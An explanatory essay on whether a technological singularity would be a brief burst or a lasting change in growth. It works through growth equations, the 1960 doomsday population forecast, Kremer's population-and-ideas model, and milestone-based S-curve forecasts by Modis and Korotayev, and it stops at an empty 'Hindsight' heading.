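# Would a technological singularity be brief or lasting?

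## What a brief or a lasting singularity would mean

A technological singularity is a period in which technology changes so fast that earlier trends stop predicting what follows. Most people who write about it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be the cause, since machines that can do research could speed up the research that improves machines. Much of the discussion has been about whether and when such a period will come, but people who agree on that can still disagree about what the world would be like afterwards. Growth might go back to its old pace in a richer world, stop, or stay fast for good.

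### Where the word comes from

In his obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about how the accelerating progress of technology, and the changes it brings to human life, made history seem to be approaching an "essential singularity", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity. It is unclear whether either man meant the term that exactly. Just before this passage, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science and turn to other things, so the two may have had a change of values in mind as much as a change of speed. But Ulam gave the conversation only one sentence and wrote nothing about what would replace human affairs as we know them.

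The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a note to an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever moved before. He did not think that anything would become infinite, and he considered a ceiling on machine intelligence possible but unlikely. He felt he was in no position to guess what principles the later machines would devise.

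Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity". In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and called its arrival the Singularity, a point where "our old models must be discarded". He could offer only an analogy for the month or two after that, the rise of humankind. He described a plateau as what would happen if the singularity failed to arrive. Hardware would level off because nobody managed to automate its design, and people would live in a golden age that was also the end of progress. He presented the two as alternatives and left open whether a plateau could also follow a singularity.

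In a debate on the Extropians email list between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge wrote that his argument left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted". The economist Robin Hanson, who had tried to keep the debate on Vinge's concept, replied that the concept then meant little more than big changes once superhumans exist. Another participant, Mitchell Porter, said he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin, and that change would keep accelerating for ever.

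Some definitions of "singularity" already imply whether it would be brief or lasting. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings. One is the inflection point of an S-curve, where growth is steepest and begins to slow, so a slowdown follows by definition. Another is a shift to a new form of organisation, which implies that something lasting comes after it. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sorts the uses by strength. The loose sense covers ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and the moderate sense is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, more clearly called a "mathematical singularity", speed and intelligence go to infinity. The loose sense is the best one for asking what happens afterwards, because it doesn't assume an answer.

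### How long it takes and what it leaves behind

A singularity could be brief in two senses. The transition, meaning the period in which the growth rate is itself changing, could be short, or the fast growth could end and the world return to something like its earlier pattern. The two are independent, so an argument that the transition must be short does not show that its results will fade. A tray of water takes a few hours to freeze and can stay frozen for years. Similarly, a ten-year transition could leave growth permanently higher, and a century-long one could end with growth back where it started.

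Economists' distinction between level effects and growth effects helps with the second claim. A level effect is a one-time gain that leaves society richer but growing at its old rate, while a growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. For example, a worker who moves to a job at double the salary but still gets a 3% rise every year has had a level effect. A colleague who stays at the old salary but now gets 6% a year has had a growth effect, and overtakes the first worker after about 24 years.

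Once a singularity has begun, output could return to its old growth rate from a higher level, plateau, keep growing at a higher rate, or grow ever faster until it reaches a limit. To compare these paths, suppose an economy produces 1 unit today and grows by 3% a year, which doubles output every 23 years. A singularity then raises the growth rate to 30%, which doubles output every 2.6 years.

| Path | Output after 10 years | Output after 50 years |
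|---|---|---|
| No singularity (3% throughout) | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Return to the old rate (30% for ten years, then 3%) | 14 | 45 |
| Plateau (30% for ten years, then zero) | 14 | 14 |
| Lasting higher rate (30% throughout) | 14 | about 500,000 |
| Acceleration (growth starts at 3% and rises in step with output) | 1.4 | wherever the limit lies |

If growth returns to 3% after the fast decade, the decade has a pure level effect, which means it permanently leaves the economy about ten times as large as it would otherwise have been but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. The economy grows as much in those ten years as it otherwise would in 89, so society reaches every later milestone 79 years early. That is an enormous change for anyone who lives through it.

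An economy that stagnates after a singularity is still three times as rich in year 50 as one that never had a singularity, which catches up only in year 89. If growth instead stays at 30%, the economy is some 11,000 times as large by year 50 as one that returned to 3% growth. Hanson reads history as a series of lasting shifts like this, from one steady growth mode to a faster one.

The speed of a burst of growth is poor evidence about what comes next. Three of the rows are identical for the first ten years, so an economist living through that decade could not tell from output alone which of the three she was in, even with perfect measurements.

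Output also doesn't capture everything that could last. Laws, the kinds of work people do and the distribution of power may change permanently on any of the four paths, including the one on which growth returns to 3%. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan gave an extreme case in which human beings might dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national output. A regime change is a transition that lastingly alters the pattern of growth or the way society works. Institutions could also stop changing while the economy kept growing, which is known as lock-in.

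### The growth equations

The paths correspond to a few simple equations. Let A be the growing quantity (output, technology or population), A₀ its value at the start, and dA/dt the speed at which it changes at a given moment. Exponential growth follows

dA/dt = kA, with the solution A(t) = A₀e^(kt).

The increase in A is proportional to its current level, so the percentage growth rate k and the doubling time, about 0.69/k, stay constant. A is finite on every date, however long this growth continues.

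Hyperbolic growth follows

dA/dt = kA², with the solution A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t).

Here the percentage growth rate is kA, which rises as A rises. This might be because a richer stock of technology supports more researchers and gives each of them better tools. The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), when A becomes infinite. The last row of the table uses this equation with k = 0.03. After 30 years output is only 10 but is growing at 30% a year. After 33 years it is 100 and growing at 300% a year, and four months later the formula gives infinity.

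Endless doublings can fit into a finite time if each takes half as long as the one before. In this example the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. Chalmers quotes a version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computers design their own successors and their speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six more months. The total time in years is S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on. Halving every term gives 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which is the same sum without its first term, so S/2 = S − 2, which means S = 4 and all the doublings fit within four years.

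The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on an empirical assumption that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the 1998 debate, Hanson objected that the time computer hardware takes to double its performance had not shrunk in proportion to the number of people working on it. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback and did not consider it plausible as it stood. How quickly the doubling times shrink also matters. If the doublings took 2 years, then 1, then ⅔, then ½ (2 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the total time would grow without bound. Growth would be super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, yet A would be finite on every date.

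The exponent 2 is only a convenient choice. Sandberg discusses the general form dA/dt = gA^φ. Growth is exponential if φ equals 1, and its percentage rate falls over time if φ is below 1. If φ is above 1 by any amount, A reaches infinity at a finite date, as Johansen and Sornette (2001) also point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. The date depends heavily on the exponent. If A again starts at 1 and initially grows at 3% a year, it reaches infinity after 33 years with an exponent of 2 and after 333 years with an exponent of 1.1.

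No real economy becomes infinite, so researchers have interpreted models that reach infinity at a finite date in different ways. Sandberg says economists mostly seem to choose equations for the growth of knowledge that rule out this result. He thinks this is too strict, since a model can describe the present and near future well and still fail later, when some factor it leaves out becomes important. Johansen and Sornette fitted a curve of this kind to world population from the year 0 to 1998, extending an analysis that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960. They treat the date at which the curve becomes infinite as the sign of an abrupt "change of regime". Chalmers expects the laws of physics to stop the growth of speed and intelligence, but perhaps only after both are close to their physical limits.

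Sandberg's defence of these models seems right, but it implies that we can't use them to predict the aftermath. A hyperbola can fit the acceleration well and then break down just as the aftermath begins. Acceleration is the path most certain to end, and we can't tell from its equation whether a plateau, a collapse or steady fast growth comes next.

Logistic growth has its ending built in. It follows

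dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K), with the solution A(t) = K/(1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)e^(−rt)),

where K is a ceiling and r the percentage rate when A is tiny. At 1% of the ceiling the factor in brackets is 0.99, and the curve is practically exponential. At half the ceiling A gains the most per year in absolute terms, though the percentage rate has already dropped to half of r. At 90% of the ceiling a tenth of r is left. The whole rise can be quick. Moving from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, so with r at 30% it is over in less than 15.

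Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow like this if the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts and each new one is harder to find than the last. A singularity would then be the very brief period in history when we go from knowing little to knowing nearly everything. He adds that other forms of value might still grow after knowledge and technology level off.

### Substitutes and bottlenecks

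All these equations treat A as a single quantity that drives its own growth. Real production needs several inputs, and some of them may not speed up. One of the editors who published Good's 1962 essay made this point in an inserted note, warning that some scientific problems might delay even a very capable machine for a very long time.

Economists describe how inputs combine with the CES formula, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

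Y = [aM^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is output, M could be the work of machines and L the work of people, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how strongly firms shift from one input to the other when their relative price changes. Two brands of flour are close substitutes, so σ is very high. Ovens and cooks are poor substitutes, so a restaurant with one cook gains almost nothing from a hundredth oven. When σ is below 1, the scarce input is a bottleneck.

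Suppose machine and human work both start at 1 with equal weights, and machine work then rises a thousandfold while human work stays constant. If the two are perfect substitutes, output rises about 500 times. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2 it rises 266 times, and with σ = 1 about 32 times. With σ = 0.5 output only about doubles, and adding more machines could never raise it beyond double. With a milder bottleneck, at σ = 0.8, output rises about eightfold and its ceiling is 16 times the starting level, so the economy could double several times before anyone noticed the limit.

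The same number, σ, can determine which path an economy takes. Suppose machine work grows at 30% a year forever and human work at 3%. If σ is above 1, output growth climbs towards 30%, which is a growth effect. If σ is below 1, output growth falls back towards 3% however fast the machines multiply, and it falls to zero if human work is constant. But σ may not stay the same, because it describes how well machines can do what people do at a particular time. If a machine learns the cook's job, for example, σ changes for the restaurant.

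## The population explosion that was due to become infinite in 2026

Most forecasts of a mathematical singularity concern machines that nobody has built yet, so we can't check the forecasts against what happened. The exception is world population. In 1960 three engineers at the University of Illinois fitted an equation to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and the equation reached infinity in November 2026. As of early October 2026, the world has a little over 8 billion people. We know how the acceleration in population growth ended and have a fairly good idea why.

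### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began *Doomsday* with the way biologists usually describe growing populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so they reproduce more slowly as the bottle fills up, and their numbers follow a logistic curve to a ceiling. The three engineers suspected that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A large coalition may protect its members from nature better than a small one, in which case the growth rate would rise with population.

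They assumed that the percentage growth rate is proportional to some power of the population N, and let the data determine which power:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), with the solution N(t) = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

Here a₀, k and K are constants and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The engineers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and looked for the constants that fitted them best. The result was

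N(t) = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

with a typical error of about 7%. When k is 0.99, the exponent in the growth equation is 2.01, so this is almost exactly the hyperbolic growth of the previous section. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains. Starting in 1827, 200 years before the end, population doubles by 1927, again by 1977 and again by 2002.

The exact day was a joke. The decimal .87 points to the middle of November, and von Foerster's birthday was November 13, which falls on a Friday in 2026. The fit's margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to Time's 1960 news report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite and used the claim to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would cause.

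He and his colleagues took that trouble seriously. They thought the pessimists of their day were wrong to expect famine, because technology had kept up with population for over a hundred generations. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They proposed a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. The infinity was therefore a forecast of what would happen if population kept growing as it had before.

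Here are the formula's results for several years. The actual figures up to 1990 are those the economist Michael Kremer used, and the later ones are standard estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Annual growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

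For the start of October 2026 the formula gives about 1.4 trillion.

In 1990 the world had more people than the doomsday formula predicted, even though population growth had peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Someone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was doing well, or was even too cautious, but the falling growth rate was an earlier sign that it was going wrong. Growth in 1960 had been faster than the formula predicted, so it took decades of slower growth for the total to fall behind.

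### More people, more ideas

The engineers said little about why a larger population should grow faster, apart from their remarks about coalitions. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the same kind of growth from an economic model. The model uses the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. It takes as much thought to invent a plough for one village as for a continent. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

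Suppose that output Y depends on technology A and population P, while the amount of land stays fixed:

Y = AP^α.

α is less than 1 because each additional farmer on the same land adds less food than the one before. Income per person is then A/P^(1 − α). Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that when people have more than they need to maintain their numbers, the population grows until the surplus is gone. If that income is ȳ, the population that technology can support is

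P = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α)).

With α at ⅔, for example, doubling A allows eight times as many people, and 1% growth in technology allows about 3% growth in population. Finally, technology grows faster when there are more potential inventors:

(dA/dt)/A = gP,

where g is each person's research productivity. Putting the last two equations together gives

(dP/dt)/P = gP/(1 − α).

The population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth is hyperbolic. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output supports more people.

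Kremer compared this with population estimates for 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. He also found that the relationship weakened as growth levelled off from the 1960s onwards.

### How rising incomes broke the loop

The simple model assumes that population adjusts to new technology immediately. In Kremer's fuller version, the adjustment takes time because people can only have so many children. As long as technology improves slowly, births keep up and incomes stay low. But the speed of invention rises with population, and at some point technology improves faster than population can grow. Income per person then starts to rise quickly.

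Kremer assumes that more income raises population growth in poor societies and lowers it in rich ones. Extra food keeps more children alive in poor societies. As people get richer, they have fewer children because their time is worth more, they spend more on each child's education, and women give up higher wages to raise children. Demographers call the move from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Death rates usually fall first, so population grows fast until birth rates follow. In Kremer's data, world population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s and 1.8% a year in the 1980s. It now grows by less than 1% a year.

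The link from output to population failed. People still had ideas and ideas still raised output, but parents no longer had more children as output grew. Women worldwide had about five children each in 1960 and now have a little over two, which is roughly what the engineers wanted their peoplo-stat, a global control mechanism, to achieve. Some governments did push birth rates down, China's most forcefully, but no such mechanism was necessary.

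The demographic transition ended the loop, but the loop would have failed eventually even if parents had wanted as many children as they could feed. In 2025 the formula requires the population to double in less than a year, which is impossible for a species with nine-month pregnancies and long childhoods.

In Kremer's model, the same hyperbolic growth in the past is compatible with different futures. If population settles at a constant level and each new idea raises technology by the same percentage as earlier ones, technology keeps growing at a constant rate. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, the growth rate of technology depends on the growth rate of population and falls towards zero once population stops growing. And if rich societies keep having too few children to replace themselves, population shrinks towards zero.

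The blogger Scott Alexander extended the argument to the economy in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). In the estimates he plots, the time the world economy takes to double shrinks for most of history, on course to reach zero in the early 21st century, but stops shrinking around 1960. He attributes this to population. In a farming society, more money meant more food, more people and therefore more inventors. An industrial society puts much of its money into machines such as tractors, which raise output but can't invent anything. Growth stopped accelerating without a dependable way to turn money into researchers, though he adds that AI might provide one.

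Alexander calls his essay very speculative, and population can't be the whole explanation. The number of researchers has risen much faster than the population, because countries have sent a larger share of their young people to university. He acknowledges this and suggests that the easiest discoveries may also have run out. "Cancelled" is a good word for what happened to the acceleration. In the terms of the previous section, the economy left the path of acceleration but kept growing at a pace that no farming society ever sustained.

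### What replaced the infinity

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found several regimes instead of one hyperbola. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated until about 1700, following a curve that would have become infinite in 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and the projected date of infinite population moved up from 3130 to 2030. Yakovenko attributes this change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

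This undermines the claim that people could have predicted the date of the infinity many centuries ago. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Alexander writes that even an ancient Egyptian could have found the right century for the economy's singularity. If Yakovenko's regimes are right, anyone who extrapolated population growth before 1700 would have predicted a date about 1,100 years too late. The infinity would then fall in our century only because the trend changed 300 years ago.

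To see when growth left the hyperbola, Yakovenko plots 1 divided by the population. Hyperbolic growth becomes a straight line on this graph and hits zero on the date of the infinity. The data follow such a line fairly well from 1800 to 2000 and then bend away from it. He replaces the hyperbola with

N(t) = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²),

where t₀ is 2030, C is 263 billion and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ makes almost no difference and the curve is hyperbolic. In 2030 the denominator is 32 instead of zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion. By 2062 it has fallen to 5.8 billion, its level in 1998.

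I would not rely on this forecast of a peak. The future half of the curve mirrors the past half because the formula squares (t₀ − t), and no data on a decline exist yet. The curve also has population growing fastest in about 1998, at 1.6% a year, some three decades after the real peak of 2%. World population was already 8.06 billion in 2023 and was growing by about 70 million a year, enough to pass 8.23 billion within three years.

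The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had proposed a different ending in the 1990s. In his model the number of people added each year levels off and then falls, but never becomes negative:

dN/dt = C/((t₀ − t)² + τ²), with the solution N(t) = (C/τ) arccot((t₀ − t)/τ).

The arccotangent is an angle that goes from zero in the distant past to π in the distant future, so population rises to a plateau of πC/τ. Kapitza related τ to the length of a human life because he thought a population can't transform itself much faster than people live and reproduce. His 1996 version set t₀ at 2007, τ at 42 years and C at 186 billion, which puts the plateau at about 14 billion. Half of the rise happens in the 84 years centered on 2007. In a later version, Kapitza moved the midpoint to 2000 and lowered the plateau to between 10 and 12 billion. Andrey Korotayev has since included this kind of slowdown in a wider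 theory of history.

Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's curve because it implies that the number of people added each year should peak on the date when the old hyperbola becomes infinite. He puts that date at 2030, but the number had already started to fall years earlier. Still, Kapitza's 1996 formula fits the population figures decently. It gives 0.89 billion people for 1800, 3.2 billion for 1960 and 8.3 billion for 2020, when the actual figures were about 0.9, 3.0 and 7.8 billion. For 2020 it is far closer than the doomsday formula, which gives 27 billion.

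So two formulas can both fit the last two centuries reasonably well even though one implies that population is about to fall by billions and the other that it is about to rise by billions. The United Nations uses another method, projecting births and deaths separately, and expects a peak of a little over 10 billion in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) fitted an ecological growth model to the period in which growth has slowed and estimated a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. The long acceleration is very little help in deciding which of these forecasts is right.

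### Was there ever a hyperbola?

The loop is less instructive if population never grew hyperbolically, and the evidence from before 1700 is poor. Kremer took most of his early figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who had no censuses to work from before 200 BC, only archaeology and anthropology. Other long-run series often aren't independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that the economist Angus Maddison relied heavily on the same atlas for everything before 1500. On Equitable Growth, the economist Brad DeLong warns that similar estimates can all be wrong.

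Kremer partly answered this by arguing that random errors should make his pattern harder to find. If historians underestimate the population in one century, growth into the next looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. That would hide a loop in which large populations grow quickly. He also argued that McEvedy and Jones saw history as a series of technological leaps followed by pauses, so they had no reason to skew their estimates towards a hyperbola.

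Population growth has accelerated over the long run. Kremer's figures imply rates of less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.04% from then to the year 1, and 2% in the 1960s, differences too large to plausibly be due to error. But hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to rise in proportion to population, and his table shows long stretches when it didn't. Population grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BC, from 50 to 100 million, but only 0.07% a year between the years 1 and 1600, from 170 to 545 million. Kremer attributes the slow periods to shocks, above all the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. That's possible, but then shocks would have obscured the feedback loop for much of recorded history.

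In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of agriculture to the 20th century, and doubted that the data support it. The pattern could instead be a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. A commenter on the essay pointed out that he was mostly rejecting one particular speed of acceleration. Growth that accelerates more slowly than that can still become infinite at a finite date, so his evidence doesn't rule out a weaker feedback loop. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Holden Karnofsky, who has used the feedback loop in his own arguments about AI, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes.

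The best evidence for the loop may come from comparing isolated regions, which doesn't require a good time series. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500 the Old World did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of land area. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the four regions still inhabited would fall in this order by chance one time in 24.

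I find this persuasive evidence that population mattered, but it only ranks four places, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model also predicts population densities poorly. With its constants set to match the Old World in 1500, it gives the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, while Kremer estimates the actual density was 0.36. So the test supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but it provides little evidence about whether growth followed a hyperbola.

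None of this casts doubt on the forecast's failure, because population figures since 1950 are reliable. It remains uncertain whether the pattern that ended in the 1960s had lasted thousands of years or about 300.

### From population to other feedback loops

The population case shows that hyperbolic growth can end without reaching infinity or causing disaster. Growth slowed because one link in the feedback loop weakened, while most people were becoming richer and living longer. Bradshaw and colleagues would object that it is too early to celebrate, since they think the Earth can't support even today's population without major changes in how we use land, energy and other resources. But environmental damage didn't stop the acceleration. Kremer attributes the slowdown to richer parents wanting fewer children, which fits the timing much better than famine or a shortage of resources does.

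Other such loops may not end this gently. This one was unusual because its own success undermined it. It made people richer, and richer people had fewer children. A forest fire is also a feedback loop, in which heat ignites wood and burning wood produces more heat, but trees don't become less flammable as the fire spreads. The fire continues until it runs out of fuel or the weather changes. Before expecting another loop to end as population growth did, we would need to know whether its growth also causes something that slows it down.

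We would also need to know how fast the slowest step in a feedback loop can go. In the loop between population, ideas and output, people needed about two decades to grow up, which limited its speed however quickly ideas and output grew. A factory can copy a machine much faster than a family can raise an inventor, so a loop that relied on machines might not have the same limit. Energy supply or the time experiments take could still limit it.

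## The view that rapid change is the middle of an S-curve

World population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1960s, and most forecasters now expect it to peak or level off. Several writers think that technology and society as a whole are following a similar path. They take the speed of modern change as a sign that we are near the steepest part of an S-curve. A singularity would then be the period of fastest change in history, followed by slower change.

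### A society growing up

The biophysicist John Platt gave an early version of this view in his 1965 *Science* article "The Step to Man". A boy doesn't go on growing forever, he wrote, and when he stops, his real accomplishments are only beginning. Platt saw humanity as being in "a unique transitional crisis, like adolescence", moving from an undeveloped technological society to a fully developed one. He thought countries like the United States might already be past the worst, and that slower growth could become one of the major social phenomena of the next 30 years.

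Platt's first reason was that many exponential trends were about to run into physical or financial limits. His second was that even where technology kept improving, the improvements would change daily life less than earlier ones had. Sailing around the world used to take months, but by 1965 a jet could reach almost any point on the globe in less than a day. Cutting that flight to six hours couldn't make as much difference.

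He expected knowledge and biological technology to keep advancing indefinitely, and production and trade to be higher than in his own day. But he thought the structure of society would settle, after a short transition, into forms that might last for hundreds or thousands of years.

Sixty years later we can check his main examples.

| Trend | View in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Travel speed | Jets at 600 miles an hour already bring most of the social change | Airliners still fly at about that speed, and no supersonic airliner has replaced Concorde, which retired in 2003 |
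| Accelerator energy | Many doubt another 100,000-fold rise in 35 years | Beam energy rose about 30-fold by 2000 and 230-fold by 2022, but physicists learned to use it much better |
| Research share of US national income | Not far above 3% | About 3.5% |
| World population | 6 billion by 2000, then a levelling-off if governments act soon | 6 billion in 1999 and over 8 billion now, growing less than half as fast as in 1965 |
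| Computing speed | A factor of 10 or 100 is in sight, but not another 100,000 in 20 years | About 600-fold in 20 years and over 300 billion-fold by 2022 |

Travel and research spending went much as Platt expected. He also calculated that in a stable population with long lives, half the people would be over 40 and only a fifth would be under 15. The United States is close to that today, with a median age of about 39. But he was wrong to count malaria and tuberculosis among the diseases that medicine had essentially wiped out. Together they still kill well over a million people a year.

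The accelerators are a harder case. In 1965 the largest machines fired one beam at a stationary target, which wastes most of the energy. Physicists then learned to make two beams collide head-on. A machine of the older kind would have needed a beam almost 70,000 times as energetic as the best one of 1965 to match the collisions at the Tevatron, near Chicago, in 2001. By that measure, colliding beams nearly achieved the 100,000-fold rise that many physicists had doubted. Progress then slowed. By 2022 the Large Hadron Collider at CERN had improved on the Tevatron about 50-fold, while the old trend of a tenfold rise every seven years would have given a 1,000-fold improvement. Platt had named money as the limit, and in 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider over its cost.

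His least accurate forecast was about computing. He argued that signals inside a computer can't travel faster than light, so the natural limit to its speed was not far off. For the fastest machines, his forecast held up fairly well until 1985. But engineers kept shrinking the parts, which gave the signals less distance to cover, and they ran first thousands and then millions of processors in parallel. Writing before personal computers, the Internet and smartphones, he also found it hard to see how better computers could change our ways of life as much as they already had.

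The correct predictions concern limits that nobody can engineer away. The Earth has a fixed circumference, and a country can't spend more than its whole income on research. The speed of light is also fixed, but it limited one way of building computers more than it limited computing as a whole. Most people expect computers to cause a singularity if anything does, so the incorrect prediction about computing matters more than the correct ones.

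### The spacing of milestones

Platt argued from separate trends, but the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2024) fits one S-curve to all of history in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. He uses 28 milestones that he compiled about twenty years earlier from thirteen sources. They run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995.

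His measure of change needs only the dates. He assumes that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and that all the milestones are equally important. The complexity that milestone i adds is then

ΔC_i = I/ΔT_i,

where I is the importance they all share and ΔT_i is the number of years until the next one. If the next milestone comes after 50 years, this one has added twice as much complexity as if it had taken 100. To these values Modis fits a bell-shaped curve,

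f′(x) = Mα/[(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))],

which is the slope of a logistic curve with ceiling M. Here x is the milestone's number in the list and not its date, x₀ is the position of the peak, and α sets how narrow the bell is. Before the peak the gaps between milestones shrink, and after it they lengthen.

The fit put the peak almost exactly at the 28th milestone and the next three milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146. An exponential curve described the past about as well, apart from the last data point, but it put the next five milestones between 2009 and 2021, with each gap about half as long as the one before. Modis argued that the exponential had failed because nothing comparable to the Internet or nuclear energy had happened in those years.

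The following year, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He refitted the curve to 14 milestones since people domesticated fire. The curve now peaks between the Internet and AI, with later milestones in roughly 2050, 2090 and 2150.

So far this slowdown is only a forecast. By Modis's dates, the gaps were still shrinking, with the last three lasting 50 years (1900 to 1950), 45 years (to 1995) and 28 years (to 2023). The new curve puts the next gap at 27 to 29 years, about the same as the last one, and the gaps clearly lengthen only after that. We couldn't observe this lengthening until the second half of the century, but an important enough breakthrough in the 2030s would be evidence against the curve.

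### A hyperbola read as a turning point

Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, came to a similar conclusion with a different curve. He took the version of Modis's list that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had used in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to argue that progress keeps accelerating. Korotayev turned each gap into a rate y, in milestones per year, and found that the rates follow

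y(t) = 2.054/(2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. With 2,000 years to go, the formula gives about one milestone per thousand years, and with 200 years to go about one per century. Each milestone falls roughly halfway between the previous one and 2029.

He then did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The list runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc, and Panov compiled it without knowing of Modis's work or using any of the same sources. The resulting curve was almost identical and becomes infinite in 2027, the same year as in von Foerster's equation for population.

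Korotayev reads the dates as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change falls for a long time, because population followed the same kind of curve and then its growth slowed. He doesn't expect anything to become infinite, and he thinks the pace of change began to slow decades before 2027, as population growth did before its own date.

If milestones had kept to Korotayev's formula after 1995, four more would have occurred by October 2026. Modis counts only one, so by his count the hyperbola has already failed, as Korotayev expected. This doesn't show that change is slowing down, because a constant rate of one milestone every 30 years wouldn't fit the hyperbola either. As evidence of an actual decline, Korotayev cites studies that find slower growth in the world economy and in technology since about 1973.

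The date depends a good deal on the method. Panov calculated 2004 from his own list, and Sergey Grinchenko, who did a similar analysis in 2001, arrived at 1981. Korotayev gave two further dates in an interview with IQ.HSE, a magazine of Moscow's Higher School of Economics. He and his colleagues divide history into four eras based on how people produce things. Hunting and gathering lasted 30,000 years, farming 9,400 and industry 525. A "cyber" era began in 1955 and should last 135 to 160 years. In their theory, every era has six phases in the same proportions, so they can also date phases that haven't happened yet.

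A calculation based on past events alone puts the singularity in 2018, which would mean that we already live in a decelerating world. But Korotayev expects a new wave of acceleration to start around 2030, as ageing populations spend more on medicine. He expects this wave to reach its turning point in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years, and sees no reason for it to be stronger than the wave of the 1950s and 1960s.

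The later date relies on transitions that the theory itself predicts, so it can't serve as evidence for the theory. Including these few assumed events moves the turning point by 88 years, which shows that past events alone don't determine its date precisely.

Korotayev's view of AI has also changed. In the interview, given during the coronavirus pandemic, he said that experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of the 12 fields of AI. He argued for a long slowdown again in *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2020). But in a 2025 article with Akaev and Ilyin, he puts the probability of human-level AI by 2027 to 2029 close to one and expects it to begin a fundamental change in how humans evolve. This forecast is hard to reconcile with a wave no stronger than the one that brought jet travel and molecular biology.

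### Hindsight

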